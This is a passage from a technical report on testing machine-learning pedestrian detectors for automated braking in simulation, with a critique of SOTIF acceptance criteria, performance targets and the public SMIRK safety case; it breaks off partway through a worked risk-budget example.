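# Testing machine-learning driving functions in simulation against triggering conditions and acceptance criteria from a safety case

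## What is tested and what a safety case asks of the tests

Driver assistance and automated driving functions brake, steer or accelerate a car based on what its sensors detect. Many of these functions rely on machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images until it can find pedestrians in new ones, for example, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They cannot determine from inspecting the trained network how it will respond to every image, so they have to test it. Much of this testing takes place in simulation because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and risky to stage. The results serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

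### How a function can be dangerous without a fault

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can still hit one if a part fails, for example if a cable works loose and the camera image goes black. ISO 26262, carmakers' established standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. But the car can also hit someone when every part works as specified and an inspection afterwards would find nothing broken. The camera might deliver a sharp image to software without bugs, and the network might still not recognise a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge.

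ISO 26262 is of little use in the second case, because engineers who follow it assume the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it. ISO addressed this gap in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022). Safety in this sense, abbreviated SOTIF, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by the function's own limits rather than by faults. ISO calls these limits functional insufficiencies and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficient specification asks for the wrong thing or omits a case, such as an uncommon road sign, while insufficient performance means that the sensor or algorithm cannot deliver what the engineers correctly specified. The person by the hedge is a victim of insufficient performance. In the standard's introduction, ISO names machine learning as a technology for which these limits are particularly important.

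Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, with a preliminary version published in 2019 and the full version in 2022, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors who are competent in the standard, and German rules on autonomous driving accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. ISO moved a second edition to the working-draft stage in July 2026.

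A functional insufficiency does harm only when there is a *triggering condition*, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors detect the ice poorly, so the car keeps its ordinary distance, and then the ice slides off. The ice is the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to adjust its distance, since omissions also count as behaviour.

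The same paper points out that ISO 21448 explains "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which the standard does not define. The paper proposes starting from harm instead and calling a behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a potential source of harm. Testers need a definition before they can count hazardous behaviours.

### The SOTIF loop

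Engineers who follow ISO 21448 work in a loop. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows a simplified version, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows it clause by clause. The loop starts with a specification of what the function should do and its *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work.

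In the risk analysis that follows, the engineers identify which behaviours of the whole vehicle could lead to harm. For a pedestrian emergency brake, the two main ones are failing to brake for a person on a collision course (a *missed pedestrian*) and braking when no pedestrian is on a collision course (*ghost braking*), in which case the driver behind may run into the car. The engineers exclude a hazardous behaviour from the analysis only if every hazard it can cause is either controllable in general or harmless. Putze and colleagues consider this filter too coarse. ISO 26262 grades severity, controllability and exposure, which is roughly how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. At this step, ISO 21448 reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions and omits exposure, without a general reason for the change. For each remaining behaviour, the engineers decide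 how much risk is acceptable.

The engineers then identify insufficiencies the function might have and triggering conditions that might expose them, such as low sun or a half-hidden child. If analysis alone shows that the function's likely response to such a condition is unacceptable, they make a *functional modification*: they improve a sensor, retrain the network, or restrict the function, for example to lower speeds. After updating the specification, they repeat the process.

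Otherwise testing begins. *Verification* covers the hazardous scenarios that the engineers already know. They test the sensing, the planning and the actuators separately and then the system as a whole, and a bad result sends them back to functional modification. *Validation* covers the scenarios nobody has thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) bases this division on whether a scenario is known or unknown and whether it is hazardous, and says that SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios of both kinds. A hazardous scenario found during validation becomes a known one. The engineers then estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are, and if that residual risk is small enough, they can argue for release. After release they keep monitoring cars in the field, partly to check the estimate.

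Simulation fits verification better than validation. Engineers can replay a known triggering condition hundreds of times with small variations, but surprises tend to come from things nobody has modelled, which a simulator does not contain. For unknown scenarios, ISO recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce such driving, including virtual test drives and scenario-based testing, and found none that could replace it entirely.

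### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

An *acceptance criterion* applies to the whole vehicle and represents the absence of unreasonable risk. It can be a number or a comparison, and the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 mentions both. Engineers could use traffic statistics to derive a limit of one accident per a given number of kilometres, or an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping assistant might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind does. A *validation target* is a value that tests must reach to support the argument that the acceptance criterion is met. A *performance target* is a limit for one element of the system, such as the detector, and ideally follows from an acceptance criterion. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses "performance target" without defining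 it, which may be one reason people confuse it with the other two terms.

An example in the annex to ISO 21448 is based on the principle that an emergency brake should not brake without cause, known as ghost braking, more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If human drivers caused one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the acceptance criterion would be at most one ghost braking per million kilometres. This is strict, since not every ghost braking ends in a collision. The criterion does not specify how to check that the brake meets it.

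The validation target sets how much testing is needed to show that the system meets the acceptance criterion. If the criterion is at most one ghost braking per million kilometres, the target might be three million kilometres of test driving without any. One million kilometres would be too few. If ghost brakings occur independently and at a constant rate, a system that averages exactly one per million kilometres has a 37 per cent chance of completing the first million without any. Over three million kilometres the chance falls to about 5 per cent, so a test with no ghost braking is good evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

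The performance target depends on how the system works internally. Suppose the detector sometimes reports a pedestrian who is not there, and later checks stop all but one in a thousand of these false reports before they reach the brakes. The detector can then produce up to one false report per thousand kilometres and still meet the target. The rate of false reports is an *indicator*, a measured quantity that engineers compare with a threshold. It is far quicker to measure than the rate of ghost braking because false reports are much more frequent. But this method relies on the figure of one in a thousand being accurate. Betschinske and colleagues warn that such a figure may depend on the system, so a value from an earlier model of the car could mislead.

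### Claims, arguments and evidence

A team that has met all its targets still has to explain in the safety case why the targets were the right ones and why the tests could have exposed a failure. The safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that a pedestrian emergency brake is acceptably safe on country roads. The team divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a document, such as a test log or an inspection record, to support it directly. Arguments connect the levels. For example, a log with few missed pedestrians supports the claim that the detector is good enough for its ODD only if the team also argues that the test images represent that ODD and that the network was not trained on them. Many teams draw the whole structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols.

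For machine-learning components the University of York has developed a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Borg and colleagues describe its six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping. The engineers settle which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component and what its safety case has to cover.
2. Safety requirements. They turn these into requirements for the component, in view of the system's architecture and its ODD.
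3. Data management. They write requirements for the data, generate or collect it, and divide it into *test splits*, parts that they keep separate for development, for internal testing and for final verification.
4. Model learning. They train the network on the development data and check it on the internal test data.
5. Model verification. They test the finished network on the verification data, which must not have influenced training in any way. This is mostly *model-level* testing, of the network alone on stored images, and the engineers look at the whole split as well as at *slices* of it, such as all images of children.
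6. Model deployment. They build the network into the complete function and run *system-level* tests, in which the function drives a simulated vehicle and its actions change what happens next.

Each of the six stages produces an argument, and together these arguments make up the component's safety case. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts, from the system's safety requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour. Engineers go through the stages repeatedly, much as they do in the SOTIF loop.

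Since December 2024 the car industry has also had its own guidance on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI parts of a vehicle. It adds a model of how errors arise in those parts, a safety life cycle, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and operation. ISO judged the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements that would fit every product, so the document centres on an assurance argument that each project must build for itself. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, could therefore combine ISO/PAS 8800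 with ISO 26262 alone.

Deriving requirements is the part that matters most for testing. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says that engineers should draw on, among other things, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space and insufficiencies found in operation. Patel and Jung note that if the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the engineers have to report this to whoever develops the surrounding system. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes someone has already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves until they ask the driver to take over. ISO already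 lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### SMIRK, an open example

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, has a public one. RISE Research Institutes of Sweden and several companies developed it in a two-year project and released the code, the data and the complete safety case for its machine-learning component. This report uses SMIRK as the running example because anyone can inspect its requirements and numbers. The system dates from 2022 and is not meant to represent the state of the art. It is a Level 1 (driver assistance) system that only controls braking.

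In the braking system that Borg and colleagues describe, a radar detects an object ahead and the software calculates the *time to collision* (TTC), the time until impact if the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. The system takes further action only if the TTC is below 4 seconds, which corresponds to about 78 metres for a car approaching a standing person at 70 km/h.

The most recent camera image then goes to a YOLOv5 neural network, a freely available object detector that processes each image once and draws boxes around the objects it recognises. The SMIRK team trained it to detect only pedestrians. If it finds one, the image and the radar data pass to the *safety cage*, the part of SMIRK that rejects detections that do not resemble the training data. There, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned to do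 this on training images, a large reconstruction error suggests that the new image is unlike them. A set of simple rules adds a sanity check, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

Some of the system's weak points follow from this order. The network never examines a person the radar has missed. The safety cage can only reject detections, which can prevent ghost braking for, say, a traffic cone. But an object rejected once stays rejected in all later images, so a single wrong rejection is enough to make the system miss a pedestrian. The published safety case covers the network, the safety cage and the software that coordinates them, but not the radar or the brakes.

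The team kept the ODD deliberately small so that a complete safety case would be feasible:

- The road is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in open green country.
- The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic.
- At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
- It is a clear day with the sun overhead, and the sensors are clean.

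SMIRK exists only in simulation, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator that supplies models of the camera, the radar and the car, an Audi A4. Together with the test scripts, these models form SMIRK's *virtual toolchain*. The team based the range of people in the simulation on the simulator's catalogue of figures, not on accident statistics or traffic observations. The catalogue contains men and women in casual and business clothes, male road workers, and boys but no girls.

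## Turning hazards into requirements and indicators

The SMIRK team began with a workshop for all the organisations in the project, where they identified and rated two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues report that the team rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, because the person may well die, and its controllability as high, because the driver can still brake. The team rated the severity of ghost braking as high, because it can also kill, and its controllability as very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

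The high controllability rating for failing to detect a pedestrian is questionable because it assumes an attentive driver, and emergency braking matters most when the driver is not paying attention.

### From two hazards to thirteen requirements

One requirement covers the whole system: SMIRK "shall commence automatic emergency braking if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking. The team split the sentence at this point into two requirements for the pedestrian recognition component, the part of SMIRK that contains the neural networks:

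- It "shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios" in which the radar reports an object with a TTC below 4 seconds.
- It "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

Both component requirements are narrower than the halves of the system requirement they came from. If the radar misses a person, SMIRK violates the system requirement even though the component meets its own. A scarecrow that resembles the pedestrians in the training images could also trigger braking without violating the requirement about unfamiliar input.

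No detector will identify pedestrians in every scenario, so the team added six numerical performance requirements. They adapted these from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020), which sets requirements for a similar detector, and took the 93 per cent figure from an example in AMLAS. The requirements apply to pedestrians on or close to the road, once the radar reports a TTC below 4 seconds.

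| Indicator | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | within 80 m |
| False negative rate (misses) | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
| Sequences of five consecutive images with no more than one miss | 99% | within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | within 80 m |
| Processing speed | at least 10 images per second | – |

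Four robustness requirements set no numerical pass limit. Within 50 metres of the car, the component has to perform as required in every situation in the ODD, and it has to identify pedestrians irrespective of their upright pose, their size and their appearance. The word "upright" excludes anyone who is sitting or lying on the road. Without a limit, a tester cannot judge whether the component meets a requirement such as "irrespective of size". In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) treat a model as robust if it still meets its performance requirements in each part of the ODD, in rain as well as in sunshine. For SMIRK, the 7 per cent limit on misses would then apply to children and to runners separately, so a low average miss rate could not hide a high rate in one group.

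The SMIRK team set no acceptable frequency for either hazard, so none of the six limits can be calculated from the hazards. Shahbeigi and colleagues try to make this kind of calculation for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They start by requiring that the car leave the safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive that the estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row. Assuming that errors tend to persist from image to image, they calculate that the lane detector has to be right in 97.3 per cent of images. They then relax this figure to 88.9 per cent, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. They end with two limits that a developer can test. *Recall*, the share of real lane markings that the network finds, must exceed 91 per cent, and *precision*,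 the share of its detections that are real, must exceed 99.5 per cent. The derivation is far more explicit than SMIRK's, but its numbers still depend on a judgement about how much error the rest of the system can tolerate.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also propose a fixed form for such requirements. Each one states the metric and its limit, the part of the ODD in which it applies, the number of inputs over which testers evaluate it, the permissible probability of failure and the confidence required. Most of SMIRK's requirements lack the last three items. Only the sequence requirement specifies a number of consecutive images, and none states a confidence.

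### When a detection counts as a hit

Testers need a rule for deciding whether a box the network draws is right. In SMIRK's data, the simulator marks the pedestrian's pixels, and a script draws the true box around them. The testers then calculate the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the network's box is 15 pixels off, the IoU falls to 2,500 / 5,500, or about 0.45. The SMIRK team set the limit at 0.5, which makes the first box a hit and the second an error. Borg and colleagues define the possible outcomes as follows:

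- True positive (a hit): the network draws a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.
- False positive: the network draws a box with an IoU below 0.5. If the image contains no pedestrian, the IoU of any box is zero.
- False negative (a miss): the image contains a pedestrian and the network draws no box.
- True negative: any part of the image with neither a true box nor a predicted one.

The SMIRK team counts false positives per image because a pedestrian detector has no meaningful false positive rate. That rate is the share of all negatives that the detector gets wrong, so calculating it requires the number of true negatives, which are the boxes that the detector rightly did not draw. This number is arbitrary because a box could have any size and position. The problem doesn't arise for a program that only decides whether an image contains a pedestrian, since it gives one answer per image and testers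 can count how often it correctly answers "no".

A detection of a real pedestrian counts as a false positive if the network's box fits poorly, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues show an example with an IoU of 0.3, in which the network's box is much too small. The true box is questionable too, since a single pixel below the person's visible arm has probably stretched it downwards. They found that newcomers struggle with the idea that a detected pedestrian can be a false positive, and they recommend training the whole project team in it. They use "false positive" only for the network's boxes and "ghost braking" only for what the car does.

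The rule is stricter for narrower people. When two boxes of equal size differ only by a sideways shift, their IoU drops below 0.5 once the shift exceeds a third of their width. For a child 40 centimetres wide, that is 13 centimetres, or about 1.5 pixels in SMIRK's camera at a distance of 80 metres. The position requirement allows an error of 50 centimetres, so a box can count as a false positive even though it locates the child well within that limit.

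In the published results, a badly placed box also counts as a miss, contrary to the definition. The final verification data contain 202,712 images with a pedestrian, which is exactly the sum of the network's 198,457 hits and 4,255 misses. No pedestrian images are left for a separate group of boxes with a low IoU, so these must be among the misses. Counting these boxes twice makes the miss rate stricter than its definition, which is the safer direction for such an error.

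### What the percentages are percentages of

Within 80 metres, the verification data consist of 158,066 images, in which the network alone, without the safety cage, scored 151,976 hits and 210 misses. Borg and colleagues divide the hits by all the images to get 96.1 per cent, which they compare with the required accuracy of 93 per cent. But 5,880 of the images contain no pedestrian, so they cannot produce hits, and the calculation does not count true negatives. The hits make up 99.9 per cent of the 152,186 images with a pedestrian.

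A perfect detector would score only 96.3 per cent by the published method. Adding more images of cones and boxes would have lowered the figure without any change to the network, and if more than 7 per cent of the images had been of this kind, even a perfect detector would have failed the requirement. Images without pedestrians do not affect recall.

For misses, the same denominator makes the limit easier for the network to meet. Within 50 metres, the limit of 7 per cent of all images corresponds to about 7.4 per cent of the images with a pedestrian. The difference is small only because almost all the images show a pedestrian.

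The effect on false positives is much larger. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows 158 of them in the 158,066 images. Ghost braking for an object can happen only where there is no pedestrian. If all 158 false positives fell in the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, the network would be wrong in 2.7 per cent of those images. SMIRK processes at least ten images per second and can brake after a single accepted detection. If it approached a traffic cone for 4 seconds and the errors were independent, it would have a two-in-three chance of braking for the cone, and its component would still satisfy the requirement as worded. A limit on false positives per image *without a pedestrian* would close this loophole.

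### From single images to whole encounters

The hazard develops over several seconds as the car approaches a person, but the limits on correct detections and misses apply to single images. SMIRK takes half a second to process five images, and a car at 70 km/h covers almost 10 metres in that time. The miss rate per image is not enough to determine how often the network misses a person in five images in a row.

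If the network misses a person in 7 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the network detects a given person in all five images or in none, the probability is 7 per cent, about 40,000 times higher. Partial correlation gives intermediate values, such as 0.4 per cent if a miss has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, and 4.6 per cent if that chance is 90 per cent. The miss rate is 7 per cent in all of these cases, so readers cannot work out the probability of five misses in a row from a test report that gives only the miss rate.

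Misses are likely to be strongly correlated, because successive images are nearly identical and whatever confused the network is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a detector that missed a real vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 images in a row at ten annotated images per second. Even a detector that missed the vehicle in half of all images at random would practically never produce such a run. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that no limit on probabilities can cover failures that a particular input triggers every time, and that engineers have to eliminate these failures during development.

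Only one of SMIRK's six performance requirements, the one on sequences, addresses this problem. It requires at most one miss in 99 per cent of five-image sequences. To meet it, a detector needs a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent or less if its errors are independent, and 1 per cent or less if they are fully correlated. Both are stricter than the 7 per cent limit. But the requirement pools sequences from all encounters, so the 1 per cent of sequences that may fail could all come from the same few people. The published tests also allow 3 per cent of sequences to fail instead of 1 per cent, without explanation, and one measured value lies between these two limits.

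Going from per-image to per-encounter results also depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), eight consecutive misses of a stopped car are harmless, but the tracking software drops the car after the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. SMIRK's safety cage, by contrast, produces full correlation by design because its rejections are permanent.

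Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives a per-image requirement for a stop-sign detector from a requirement on whole encounters with signs. A safety analysis first determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs along that distance, this gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The system architect specifies how many images the sign must be detected in before the decision software acts, and the car's speed and braking performance determine how far from the sign the car must still be at that point. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of the images in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot recalculate the 95 per cent, but he does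 set out the steps that are missing from SMIRK.

His limit for false detections permits a false stop sign in 1 per cent of images that contain no real one. At ten images per second, that would be one false detection every ten seconds on average. This is tolerable only if the car needs several detections, or a second source such as a map, before it brakes.

A count of images also does not measure how early the car reacts. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, tested eleven cars on a track and used the collision warning as the sign that a car had detected the test pedestrian. He recommends recording response time as well as pass or fail. Some cars took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing the road, which a pass alone would not have shown.

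### Weighting errors by their danger

SMIRK's requirements weight misses coarsely by danger. They apply only below a TTC of 4 seconds, the miss rate counts only people within 50 metres, and every miss within these bounds counts the same. *Average precision*, the usual summary score for detectors, is even coarser. It averages precision over all levels of recall, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises it for ignoring what kind of object the detector missed and how fast the object was moving. The paper introduces a dataset that labels how critical it is to perceive each object, with a focus on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

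Kaul and colleagues translate each error into the driving manoeuvre that it would demand. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and take the highest value during the miss. If the object is standing still, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 (R − v·t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The formula separates errors that look identical in a miss rate. Take a car at 70 km/h that misses a standing pedestrian in five consecutive images. If the misses begin at 50 metres, the car is 40 metres away when they end and has to brake at 5.5 m/s², which is hard but possible. If they begin at 30 metres, the required value is 13 m/s². That exceeds the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues treat as the limit of emergency braking, so the car hits the person.

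For a false detection, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average deceleration by the duration of the error, which gives the speed that the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom object in their data lasted 19 seconds and would never have caused more than gentle braking, but the total loss came to 26 km/h. Each of the two hazards has its own indicator, in a physical unit that a safety engineer can compare with a limit. In two public driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen. They present the method as a way to find the errors worth investigating, not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts.

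Other proposals combine everything into one score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a worst-case factor for each image, which falls to zero if a collision would probably be fatal. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives each object a weight between 0 and 1 by multiplying its criticality by the likely severity of a collision. Criticality is close to 1 at a time to collision of 1 second and close to 0 at 4 seconds. Because pedestrians can change direction abruptly, their criticality is 1 whenever the car is closer than the distance they cover in 4 seconds, about 5 to 6 metres at walking pace. Taken literally, this rule leaves no such zone around a person who is standing still.

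The severity comes from accident statistics and rises with the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. With speed entered in km/h, the formulas of Gamerdinger and colleagues give a severity of 0.72 for a seventy-year-old hit at 50 km/h and 0.50 for an eight-year-old. Under this weighting, a detector that misses children would score better than one that misses old people equally often. This may fairly reflect who dies in such accidents, but it conflicts with SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. A team that adopts a weighted score has to defend such choices in the safety case. Borg and colleagues stayed with plain IoU partly because an assessor can follow a simple metric more easily.

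## Setting acceptance thresholds and defending them

SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss a pedestrian in up to 7 per cent of images, and an assessor will want to know why the limit is not 3 per cent or 15. A good justification derives the limit from a level of risk that people accept. Engineers look for such justifications in earlier projects, the abilities of human drivers, risk budgets for the whole vehicle and the tests that regulators prescribe.

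They also need a principle for what makes a risk acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* names four that engineers apply under ISO 21448:

- *GAMAB*, after the French for "globally at least as good": the new system must be no more dangerous overall than whatever it replaces.
- *Positive risk balance*: the harm that the system prevents must outweigh the harm that it causes.
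- *ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable": engineers keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth.
- *MEM*, "minimal endogenous mortality": the system may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same system. For example, an emergency brake that prevents 100 deaths a year and causes ten through ghost braking would have a clearly positive risk balance. But it would fail under ALARP if a cheap software change could prevent eight of those ten deaths. A safety case should therefore state both the acceptance threshold and the principle behind it.

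### Borrowing a number from an earlier project

SMIRK's accuracy limit of 93 per cent comes from an AMLAS example that gives no hazard rate, braking distance or accident statistic from which to calculate it. The example resembles Gauerhof and colleagues' detector for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, but their three performance requirements for object detection do not include the figure either.

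Borg and colleagues report that they validated the 93 per cent figure on SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that a detector is able to reach 93 per cent, which is useful to know before making it a requirement, but not that 93 per cent is safe enough. The system tests don't show that either, because the network in the car scored 96.1 per cent by the team's own calculation. A network that only just reached 93 per cent would meet the same requirement, and the car might behave quite differently with it.

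Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their own numbers, and these reasons can be checked. Their detector has to find pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. They state that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop if it brakes comfortably on a damp road, losing about 20 km/h per second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it covers only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds if it did not slow down. The other 25 metres could serve as a margin of 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h for recognising the person and deciding to brake, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not give that reason.

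SMIRK uses the same 50 metres for its limit on misses, although its car drives at up to 70 km/h and brakes with full force. The distance is probably still long enough. With a deceleration of 10 m/s², a car at 70 km/h stops in about 19 metres, which leaves more than a second and a half before it has to start braking. The SMIRK team would have to make this new argument, because the one about comfortable braking at a crossing doesn't apply.

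The rule that a detector may miss a person in only one of five consecutive images changed even more when it was carried over to SMIRK. Gauerhof and colleagues justify it with two properties of their system. The camera delivers 30 images per second, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image. Five images therefore take a sixth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h covers less than 3 metres. In SMIRK, five images take half a second, in which the car covers almost 10 metres. SMIRK can also brake on a single accepted detection, so it lacks the filtering of isolated errors on which the original rule depends.

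Borg and colleagues reused the earlier requirements partly so that other researchers could compare the two systems, which is sensible for a demonstrator that will never drive on a road. A borrowed limit also gives a team something to criticise early on, when it has no data of its own. But the team also has to know the reasons for the limit and check each of them against its own speeds, image rate and software. It can't do this for the 93 per cent figure, because no reasons are given for it.

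### Comparing the system with a human driver

Most people would accept an automated car that is at least as safe as a human driver, and some laws already use this standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The regulation doesn't cover SMIRK, which only assists a driver, but the same reasoning applies.

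Accident statistics are one way to make the comparison. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Commission's non-binding guidance, pair each automated service with a human one: a robotaxi with a taxi, a shuttle with a bus, valet parking with ordinary parking. They caution that accident records do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, and that the people involved in fatal accidents are not typical of careful drivers. Databases also differ in which accidents they include and how many go unreported. A manufacturer can compensate by choosing a stricter threshold than the one derived from the statistics, though how much stricter is a judgement.

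Engineers can instead put a model of a driver into the same simulated situation as the system. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains such a model for situations like another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Engineers run the model through many combinations of speed and distance, and they expect the automated system to avoid every collision that the model driver avoids.

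The constants matter a great deal. The European Commission uses a similar calculation for road users who enter the lane of a fully automated vehicle, but with reaction times that suit a machine. The vehicle has to avoid the collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the relative speed, β the maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking and τ the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

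The two sets of constants lead to different obligations for a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a person standing in the road. Neither rule addresses exactly this case, but the same arithmetic applies. The stopping distance from the moment the risk is perceived is 53 metres in the human model and 36 metres in the machine model, even though the human model assumes harder braking. If the person becomes visible at 45 metres, the collision is unavoidable by the human standard but avoidable by the machine standard. A team that compares its system only with a human driver would therefore excuse a failure that the technology can prevent.

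Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, compares its system with a more demanding model driver that is never impaired and always watches the conflict. The model driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would have expected, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to the reactions of real people. This is more realistic than a fixed reaction time of 0.75 seconds, because people react faster to a car that swerves violently than to one that drifts. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because the result depends on when analysts judge that the surprise occurred.

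All of these model drivers may react too late, but they always recognise a pedestrian in plain view. A neural network can fail to do so, for no reason that would be obvious to a person. Comparing the system with a model driver sets a deadline for braking in each situation, but does not establish how often the system may miss that deadline because the network did not recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat. No network would pass if such failures were never allowed, so the team has to derive a permissible frequency from the risk.

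### Dividing up a risk budget

The European Commission requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to define their own acceptance criteria and to derive validation targets from them. In a footnote, it suggests that manufacturers could consider 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for market introduction. This figure comes from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left this part unchanged.

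The figure would allow roughly one death every two years in a fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drove ten hours a day, or about 5.5 million hours a year in total. The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of a fully automated vehicle type per year.

Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this criterion is only an example and that manufacturers may use other measures, such as deaths per kilometre, injuries, collisions or impact energy. They note that it describes the whole transport system, not a particular vehicle or ODD. A bus shuttle on a closed campus and a truck on a motorway probably should not have the same threshold. They add that people may tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from conventional ones, and they consider it good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

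Engineers have to divide the budget several times to get from deaths per hour to a target for a pedestrian detector. Every number in the following example is invented except the EU figure.

1. The manufacturer starts with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and reserves a tenth of this for missed pedestrians, which leaves 10⁻⁸.
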